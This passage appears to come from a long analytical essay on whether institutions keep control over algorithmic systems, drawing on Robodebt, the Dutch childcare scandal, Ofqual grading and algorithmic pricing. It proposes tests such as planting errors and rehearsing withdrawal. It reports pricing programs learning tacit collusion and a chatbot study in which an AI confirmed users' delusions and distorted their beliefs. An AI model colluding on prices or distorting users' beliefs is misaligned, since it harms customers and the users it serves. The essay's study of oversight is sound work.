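Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop or limit trading after a sharp move. From June 2010, trading in a share paused if its price moved too far within five minutes. In 2013, a more precise rule replaced this one. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, blocks trades outside the band, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. Trading across the whole market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading stops until the next day.

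The market-wide rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. But safeguards that make sense separately can also interact badly, as the rules for individual shares did on 24 August 2015, when they caused more than 1,200 pauses. Many of these involved exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. Traders struggled to price a fund when trading in some of its holdings had stopped.

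Circuit breakers suit markets because everybody can see the price, a few exchanges can stop nearly all trading, and most people can wait 15 minutes. None of these conditions holds for the woman in the benefits example. The five systems in her case interact over months, and no organisation watches a figure that would show their combined effect. A pause might even harm her, since if a bank stopped lending as a precaution, she would be left without a loan.

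### Software that learns to keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road both charge €1.80 a litre. Either could cut its price to €1.75 and win customers, but if the other matched the cut the next day, both would sell about as much as before at a lower price. Owners who understand this may keep their prices at €1.80 without discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion. Can pricing software learn it too?

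Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program estimated how profitable each price would be, given the prices the firms had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and then updated the estimate based on the profit it made. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

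The pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This meets the test for joint steering because the programs pushed prices in one direction and restored them after a disturbance, although each was designed only to increase its own profit.

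It is much less certain that real markets work like this. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how this kind of program works and saw no immediate reason for alarm, partly because it learns so slowly. A shop could not spend hundreds of thousands of rounds experimenting with its prices. Pricing agents built on language models may not need that many. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that such agents quickly reached high prices in simulated markets, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

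Prices also depend on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared programs that learn only from the price they actually charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. Even when the programs gave no weight to future profits, the first kind could end up near the monopoly price, while the second kind priced competitively. The threat of retaliation cannot affect a program that ignores future profits, so some high prices in these simulations come from poor learning rather than strategy. Customers would pay too much in either case, but an owner could fix poor learning with better software and would have no reason to change a strategy that raises profits.

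### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect in an actual market. German petrol stations have to report every price change, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors.

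Fuel stations that seemed to adopt the pricing software raised their margins (the price they charged minus what the fuel cost them), but only if they had competitors nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose only when both adopted it, and only after about a year. This pattern fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. If margins had risen only because the software predicted demand better, we would expect stations without competitors to benefit too.

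The German study's main weakness is that it infers which stations adopted the software from changes in their pricing. Those stations may have changed in other ways too, for instance by getting a new manager. Even if they did adopt the software, it may not have learned to collude. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows in theory that firms can sustain higher prices with simple rules that respond automatically to a rival's prices. A firm gains little by undercutting a rival that will match the cut within minutes. The German study is therefore better evidence that pricing software can weaken competition than that the software learns to collude, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

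### RealPage and the price of a flat

The best-known legal case involves more contact between competitors. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that landlords who should have been competing for tenants gave RealPage confidential information about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend higher rents to all of them. The government said RealPage had about 80% of the market for this kind of software.

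Under a settlement that the department and RealPage proposed in November 2025, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and because the settlement avoided a trial, no court decided how much the software had raised rents.

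If the allegations are true, landlords jointly steered rents through a shared supplier. It would be odd to call this a loss of human control to machines, because the landlords got the higher rents they wanted. This supports the objection that the owners of these systems hold the power. But a tenant cannot escape a high rent by moving if most large landlords in her city follow the same recommendations, and each can truthfully tell her that his rent is in line with the market.

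The settlement deals with the sharing of confidential data, which gave prosecutors someone to accuse. The German stations didn't need confidential data because their competitors' prices are public. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids agreements between competitors, but generally allows a firm to watch its rivals' public prices and respond to them. Landlords whose programs learned separately to keep rents high might therefore break no law, although any of them could still lower the rent.

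## Can institutions correct or withdraw a system they depend on?

A landlord can type in a lower rent in seconds, but a government department that relies on a system for its budget or daily work may find it much harder to correct or withdraw it. Three governments have had to do so in public, after systems that graded exams, recovered welfare payments and checked childcare benefits went badly wrong. Courts and official inquiries later worked out who had known about the problems and what finally made the governments act.

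### Exam grades in England

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled exams. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got and to rank the students in each subject. Its algorithm calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's earlier results, and assigned them in order of rank. It gave the teachers' estimates little weight except in small classes. An outstanding student at a school that had never had a top grade in chemistry could therefore miss one, whatever grade her teachers had estimated.

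Students got their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, according to Ofqual's figures. Students protested and lawyers prepared court cases. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government agreed to give each student the teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

Because teachers had graded more generously than examiners usually do, the switch to their grades gave far more students top grades than in earlier years, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. Ofqual had designed the algorithm to prevent this. The government could drop the algorithm in four days because it was willing to give up that goal and because Ofqual already had the teachers' grades on file. The algorithm was also new, so no office had arranged its work around it. The case shows how quickly a government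 can respond to public anger, but it is weak evidence about whether institutions can withdraw a system they depend on.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used simple income averaging. The scheme took a person's earnings from tax records, divided them evenly between the fortnights they covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

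Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the financial year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she reported nothing. The government asked people like her to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't send enough evidence, it declared a debt, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

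The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment that approved a first settlement. The judge thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers that many people on benefits don't earn a steady wage.

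Lawyers warned officials before the scheme began. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that it needed none and the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

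Other people noticed the problem too. According to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that". The tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected the method many times, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The scheme continued regardless, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The Royal Commission considered the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality apparent by the beginning of 2017. Instead of stopping it, the minister then in charge used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power.

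In November 2019, the same month lawyers filed a class action, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

This history supports the sceptics who say that people and institutions still make the decisions. People chose a crude method, kept a legal problem out of a Cabinet paper and defended the scheme for almost three years after its faults were public. The government remained in control and could have stopped the letters on any day. A better algorithm would not have made the debts lawful.

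But robodebt also supports the critics. None of the 433,000 people could stop the scheme, and many could not correct their own debt before the government took the money. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that in the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people. Without the compliance officers who would otherwise have investigated the discrepancies, fewer people could see that a debt was absurd and refuse to send the letter.

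Stopping the scheme also took much less time than repairing the damage. In 2021, the judge saw little evidence that officials had known they were acting unlawfully. The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Those documents led to a new claim that certain officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. No trial tested the claim, because the parties reached a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the simpler payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028. By then, some people will have waited more than ten years. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments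 and compensation at A$2.4 billion, well above what the government had hoped to save.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked claims afterwards. From 2013 it used the risk model mentioned earlier to help choose which applications its staff would examine. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had broken the law by using an applicant's status as Dutch or non-Dutch as one of the model's indicators.

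The model did not determine what a family owed. If a parent had made a small mistake or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back. They also treated large groups of parents as suspects for using the same childcare agency. Courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned it in October 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had debts they could never have repaid.

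The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017. Parents, a few lawyers, journalists and members of parliament then pressed for the files. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned a month later. Withdrawing the risk model in, say, 2015 might have spared some families an unfair investigation, but officials would still have applied the same rule to everyone they did investigate.

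### Why one correction took days and the others took years

| | England | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Set exam grades from school results and rankings | Averaged yearly income to find supposed overpayments | Picked out benefit claims for checking |
| Who was harmed | Students whose grades it lowered, about 39% of teachers' grades | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Tens of thousands of parents, partly through the repayment rule |
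| Who noticed | Students and teachers, on results day | Government lawyers, then recipients, the tribunal and academics | Parents and lawyers, then the Ombudsman and journalists |
| Time to correction | Four days | More than four years | About six years |
| What forced it | Protest, threatened lawsuits and university deadlines | Court cases after years of criticism | Press and parliament, and a change of mind by the highest court |

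The English students all learned their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their friends' grades and their teachers' expectations. Robodebt's letters arrived separately over several years, and each seemed to be about one person's mistake. Someone told she has a debt from years ago may doubt her own memory before she doubts the government. Stigma made the shared error even harder to notice, because people who feel ashamed are less likely to talk to others in the same position. The Federal Court of Australia noted that many people felt shame at the government treating them as welfare cheats.

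The students also had the support of parents, schools and newspapers from the first day. Many of the people Robodebt pursued were poor or ill, and suing a government is expensive. Their law firm charged a fee only if it won, and the judge doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise. The class action allowed people whose debts were too small to justify separate lawsuits to challenge the method used to calculate them. The tribunal's rulings on individual cases had failed to change that method.

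Courts did not always help. Dutch judges endorsed the harsh rule for years, so a family's appeal could fail and end up confirming the rule. An appeal corrects a system only if the judge is willing to question the rule behind the system and the agency has to apply the ruling to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials tell senior staff about significant tribunal rulings, and that the new tribunal publish its significant first-instance decisions. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

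Australia also had a usable fallback, since officials could have gone back to asking for payslips and checking them. The government would have lost money it had already counted in its budget. That made it politically dependent on the system, but a minister could have ended this dependence quickly by accepting a smaller saving.

These three scandals became famous because somebody eventually forced a correction. We cannot use them to estimate how often correction succeeds, because a system whose errors nobody has noticed would not be among them.

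### An algorithm that assessors may not overrule

Australia now has a similar dispute about care for older people. Under a programme that began in November 2025, an assessor interviews an older person who wants support at home and enters the answers into a digital tool. Algorithms then set the person's funding level and priority. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* describes eight levels of support, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Experts estimated how much support different answers should lead to, but there is no public evidence that anyone tested those estimates against the care people turned out to need.

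The assessor cannot change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. The government removed that power so that decisions would be consistent. Applicants can ask for a review, and about 800 had done so by April 2026. But Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, writes in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* (2026) that a reviewer or tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the algorithm decides again. If she is right, nobody who handles the case has even the formal authority to choose a different outcome.

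The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on the system on 26 October 2026. He found the way the government introduced it unreasonable and recommended changing the law so that assessors can override mistakes, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. The investigation did not measure how often the algorithm gets people's needs wrong, so nobody yet knows how common such cases are.

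The government has announced a new review route for some decisions and an independent review due to report in the first half of 2027. The algorithm remains in use. Letting assessors override it would not necessarily improve decisions, since many judges who overruled bail recommendations did no better than chance. The government could test this by allowing overrides in some areas and comparing how people fare there and elsewhere.

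The case suggests that Australia learned only part of the lesson of Robodebt. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in *The Guardian*, says the department had not followed the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency. Yet the Ombudsman published a critical report within a year of the launch and found the government's explanation of the system inadequate, whereas the full story of Robodebt took eight years to come out. Parliament can still restore the assessors' power by changing the law, and because the programme is new, assessors who remember working without the algorithm are still available.

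### What doctors lose when the software is off

That last advantage may be gone after ten years of use, because people who stop doing a task could become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

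The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

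If the software caused that fall, routine use made experienced doctors noticeably worse within months. But the study was observational, and nobody assigned examinations to the two periods at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season or some other change at the centres may have contributed to the fall. Once doctors had the software, they may also have chosen which kinds of patient to examine with it and which to examine without it.

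A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is rougher but doesn't need a laboratory test.

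| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either group's performance from before the software was introduced to after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. Most doctors used the software for only about a hundred examinations, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after it was removed. Neither study shows what happens to a doctor who trains with the software from her first day and uses it for ten years.

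### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI help from other changes, but so far they cover very short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three such experiments. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip problems and were not penalised for wrong answers.

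| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

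In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the gap. The result still suggests that a tool that helps someone reason through a case may do less damage than one that gives them a verdict.

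The experiments mostly show the effect of missed practice and reduced effort, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Missed practice is still a serious problem for an institution, because new caseworkers become competent by working through difficult files. If the risk model does that part of the job from their first week, they may never acquire the skill.

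### How delegation becomes lock-in

The benefits agency might keep the legal right to drop its risk model but lack the staff to work without it. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a week, and a trained caseworker can check 50 a week by hand. It would need 200 caseworkers, but after years of relying on the model it has 60, who can check 3,000 claims a week. If a court ordered it to stop using the model immediately, 7,000 claims would go unchecked every week. Training replacements might take 40 weeks, by which time the backlog would reach 280,000 claims.

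The numbers are invented, but they show how an agency that delegates work to a model can become locked in without deciding to. In the first year after buying the model, the agency could have gone back to working without it in a week. Each time it left a retiree's post unfilled, it saved money but made going back slower. No single departure mattered much, so no manager had a reason to stop the decline in staff. A judge may also let the agency keep running a faulty model because the likely backlog from withdrawing it would hurt more families than the errors do.

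Lost records make wrong decisions harder to undo. An agency has to know which decisions the system influenced and what the agency would have decided without it. Australia could cancel its unlawful debts because it could identify which ones relied on averaging, although this took a very large programme of work. If an agency's supplier updates the risk model every month and nobody keeps the old versions, the agency may be unable to find the families it wronged in March. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found direct evidence of what had happened "so lacking" that it relied heavily on emails and briefs, according to the summary of its report.

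An agency can prevent much of this if it is willing to pay. It could have caseworkers handle a tenth of claims without the model, which would keep their skills in use and show whether the model still outperformed them. It could also keep old versions of the model and practice working without any model for a week. These precautions would look wasteful in years when nothing went wrong, so an agency under pressure to cut costs would probably drop them first.

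None of the three governments had reached this kind of lock-in. All of them could do without their systems, and those that were slow to stop using them delayed because people in power didn't want to stop or didn't believe the victims. The evidence that institutions lose the practical ability to go back is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they refuse to.

### One system or many

That England withdrew one algorithm does not show that a society could withdraw a whole set of them. The government had authority over exam grades everywhere in England, but no one has similar authority over all of a bank's credit model, a landlord's pricing software and a benefits agency's risk model. These systems also have no common point where someone could halt them all, as a stock exchange can halt trading.

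Withdrawing the systems one at a time may be easier than it sounds, as long as each organisation has a fallback that doesn't depend on the others. The agency can rebuild its staff this year, and the bank can change its model next year. In England, the fallback was the judgement of the students' own teachers. But if a bank's fallback is a score from another company that uses the same underlying model, switching changes very little. And if every public agency in a region lets its experienced caseworkers go, the agencies will all be competing for the same few people when they need to rehire.

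Repairing one system does not undo its effects on other systems. When the agency repays the woman whose childcare support it wrongly stopped, her missed loan instalment stays on her credit record unless someone tells the lender and the lender agrees to remove it. Robodebt's victims can claim for some losses of this kind, but they have to prove them years later.

Successfully correcting one system may not protect people from the next. Terry Carney, a specialist in welfare law, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural reasons why governments create such risks. The aged care algorithm fits his argument. Another department introduced it two years after a Royal Commission explained what went wrong with Robodebt, and did not allow its own assessors to change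 the algorithm's decisions.

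## How to tell influence from loss of control

Assessors in Australia's aged care programme aren't allowed to change the algorithm's result, so they clearly don't decide it. Most organisations let staff overrule a system, so their rules are much weaker evidence of who decides. An observer could watch caseworkers approve a risk model's flags all day without learning whether they agree with it, can't spot its mistakes or have stopped checking. To find out, somebody has to change part of the process and see how the caseworkers respond.

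### What scale, harm and opacity leave open

If a system is everywhere, has hurt people or isn't understood by anyone, that is a good reason to investigate whether it is out of control. People often use these facts to argue that it is, but the facts don't settle the question.

Wide use of AI can reflect either delegation or loss of control. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many proposed measures fail to separate uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. For example, if everyone had AI write all their code, that might only mean they found it helpful.

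The amount of harm is also a poor guide to whether humans have lost control. Robodebt's victims had lost control of the outcome but the government had not, and nobody could tell that from the number of victims. A system may also be impossible to remove even if it has never hurt anyone.

Opacity doesn't show whether people have lost control. Anyone can follow how Robodebt averaged a year's income, but that didn't help the people who received its letters. A tenant who doesn't know how a lift works can still get home if the building has stairs.

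### Five tests

Better evidence comes from testing what people can actually do:

| Test | Evidence of lost control | Evidence of control |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors among a system's real results | Staff approve most of them | Staff catch most of them and put them right |
| Change a goal on purpose | Outcomes stay as they were | Outcomes move as intended, by a date set beforehand |
| Reverse a decision, or work without the system | It takes longer or costs more than the people affected can bear | People manage it within that limit |
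| Withdraw several linked systems at once | The fallbacks fail because they depend on one another | Essential work continues |
| Judge results by information the systems did not select | Errors come to light only if a system flags them | Outside records reveal errors, and the organisation acts on them |

The test results apply to a particular person or organisation and a particular goal because, as Chin and colleagues argue, control comes in degrees and one party can have it while another does not. For example, the benefits agency might pass all five tests while a family waiting for a payment fails the reversal test.

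### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Suppose two benefits offices each handle 10,000 cases with the same kind of system. In both, staff follow the system in 97% of cases and correctly overrule it in the other 300.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which staff follow the system | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Errors the system makes | 375 | 2,000 |
| Errors staff catch | 300 | 300 |
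| Share of errors caught | 80% | 15% |
| Errors that remain | 75 | 1,700 |

A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would think the offices equally careful. Checking the overrides wouldn't help, because she would find 300 good decisions at each office. The remaining errors are all among the 9,700 cases that nobody questioned.

She could find them with an independent audit. If people who had not seen the system's results re-examined 400 of the accepted cases, chosen at random, they would find about three errors in the north office and about 70 in the south.

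She could also plant errors. If she slipped 100 wrong results into each office's work, and they were as hard to spot as the real ones, staff would catch about 80 in the north and 15 in the south. Dividing the 300 real errors that staff caught by these rates gives the total number of errors:

300 ÷ 0.80 = 375 in the north

300 ÷ 0.15 = 2,000 in the south

The south office's checks clearly don't work, but that alone doesn't mean the agency has lost control. If it can replace the model next month or give its staff more time, it has a serious problem that it can still fix.

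### How realistic planted errors are

*EduPanel* (2026) tested this on experts who were checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If staff in the north benefits office also rejected 10% of the system's correct results, they would make about 960 mistaken overrides, more than three times the number of errors they catch.

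The experts' answers about whether they agreed with the AI showed that they could often tell when it was right and when it was wrong. But they revised 17% of their own ratings when it was right and 21% when it was wrong, so counting only revisions would have suggested that they could hardly tell the difference.

The experts also caught 55% of errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. A manager who plants obvious errors will therefore overestimate what share of the system's errors her staff catch. If staff in the south office caught 60% of the planted errors, she would calculate that the system had made 500 errors and that 200 remained, when there were really 1,700 left.

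Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran into the same difficulty when he tested AI reviewers instead of people. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information. Litvak doesn't know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers, and he didn't measure false alarms. A benefits agency should probably plant some omissions too, such as a file with the hardship exemption left out. The agency would also have to intercept each planted error before it stopped a real family's payment.

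### Changing a goal and watching the outcome

Suppose parliament decides that stopping a rightful payment is worse than missing a small fraud. The agency could announce that it will halve the number of wrongly stopped payments within six months and accept some extra fraud in return. If the number falls as planned, the agency is still in control. If it issues new instructions and retrains its staff but nothing changes for two years, it probably isn't.

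The number might also fall for other reasons, such as an improving economy. The agency could check for this by making the change in half its offices first and comparing them with the rest. It should also count stopped payments by asking families, since an office under pressure might start calling these payments "paused".

The model might not be the cause of a failure, because large agencies were slow to change long before they had risk models. We would need to know how long a similar change took when caseworkers chose the files. The agency's success would not show that claimants had any control, because they didn't set the goal.

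### Timing a reversal

The agency could measure how quickly it corrects individual mistakes by taking a random sample of wrongly stopped payments and counting the days from each complaint until the family got its money back. The count should also include any further time needed to repair the family's credit record. An average would hide the longest delays. If half of families get their money in a week and a tenth wait a year, some of those who wait longest may lose their homes.

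The agency has to try working without the model to find out whether it could. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it would require them to keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and arrangements for deliberation that people would need.

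Repeating the exercise every year would show a trend. Suppose a team needs ten days to check 1,000 claims by hand in the first year, 30 days in the third and 90 in the fifth. The agency could still go back to checking by hand in any of those years, but it would be losing the ability to do so, and it would find this out while it still had time to train people.

A ministry can wait longer than a tenant, so an agency shouldn't set the limit on how long its claimants wait. If it did, it could pass the test by declaring every delay reasonable.

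### Withdrawing linked systems together

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off one system may leave others running, and people or other software may have already acted on the results of the system that was switched off. To stop the whole process, people have to know which parts are involved, have authority over them, and be able to keep essential services going in the meantime.

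An organisation that could manage without its AI systems may be unable to if others switch theirs off at the same time. Suppose a benefits agency, a housing office and a hospital each plan to bring in 50 temporary workers if their systems fail, all from the same staffing company, which has 60 people available. Any one of them could cope, but if all three switched off their systems in the same week, they would be 90 workers short.

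Public bodies in one region could rehearse working without their AI systems by listing what each would rely on instead and then suspending the systems for a day. Including banks and landlords would be harder, since nobody has authority over all of them. This lack of common authority is evidence about the systems' joint effect, but it is weaker evidence than a failed trial because nobody had authority over every shop, café and landlord before computers either.

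### Information the systems did not select

Investigators who open only flagged files can't tell what a risk model misses. To judge the model, the agency needs information that doesn't depend on what the model flags. It could investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, or ask food banks how many of their visitors have recently lost a payment.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the main US food-benefit programme, gives an idea of how much such information might add. The researchers assumed that the AI could detect only some kinds of error. Even when it detected all of those, checking only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 when staff also reviewed cases in the ordinary way, including unflagged ones. Because the AI's blind spots were assumed, the simulation doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does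 show why improving a system can't replace looking at the cases it doesn't flag.

This test is harder to apply if people also use AI to do the checking. Kulveit and colleagues worry that reviews of AI decisions in government may come to depend on more AI. A separate system could still help if it used different data and made different mistakes, but an agency would need evidence that it did.

### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

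Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment directly in *Who's in Charge?* by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

One paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. After talking to a chatbot, they might wrongly believe that the forest is worthless scrub. They might feel pressed into ranking jobs above wildlife when they don't really think that. Or they might submit a comment on the plan that the chatbot wrote for them and that misstates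 their view.

A transcript rarely shows what a person deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation had severe potential if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. They called disempowerment *actualized* only if the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had drafted.

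One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard of agreement because the scale has only four levels.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
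| Signs of actions that did not fit the user's values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The researchers found no signs that value judgements had actually been distorted. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily.

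Potential also seemed to rise over time. Sharma and colleagues found a sharp increase in moderate or severe potential around June 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't say why, but one possibility is that users sent fewer complaints about simple failures as chatbots got better at basic tasks, which would leave troubling conversations as a larger share of the sample.

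Users rated conversations that had the potential to disempower them higher than average. According to Anthropic's *disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the research, ratings tended to be poor when users seemed to have acted on what the chatbot wrote. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so user satisfaction is no better than scale of use as a measure of control.

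The study covers only one company's chatbot, Claude, and looks at each conversation separately. Someone who regretted a message the next day but never told Claude would not appear among the actualized cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The study warns against treating its figures as precise.

It also has little direct bearing on whether narrow systems jointly take control. It covers individuals who chose to consult a single general-purpose model, whereas the woman in the benefits example never chose the agency's risk model or her landlord's pricing software. And the definition concerns what people believe and do, not what they are able to change. If she fully understood her situation, knew what mattered to her and acted on it, she would count as empowered even while her payment was still blocked. Somebody who lets a chatbot write all his messages might count as disempowered even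 if he could easily stop.

The definition also mostly leaves out lost skills. Sharma and colleagues don't consider people disempowered just because they use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. That seems right for a driver, but a benefits agency may be unable to stop using its AI model if all its caseworkers have forgotten how to check a claim.

### When a loss is permanent

Claims about the future of humanity need stronger evidence than claims about one agency. For Sienicki and Sienicki, humanity is permanently disempowered when people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI or handing over decisions for a while is not enough. People can keep their influence without supervising every action, provided they can challenge important decisions and change what the systems are for.

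Low influence and loss of control can each occur without the other. While Robodebt was running, the people it pursued had very little influence, but courts and ministers could still end the scheme. An agency with no fallback may successfully correct its model every week, yet have no way to recover if those corrections ever stopped working.

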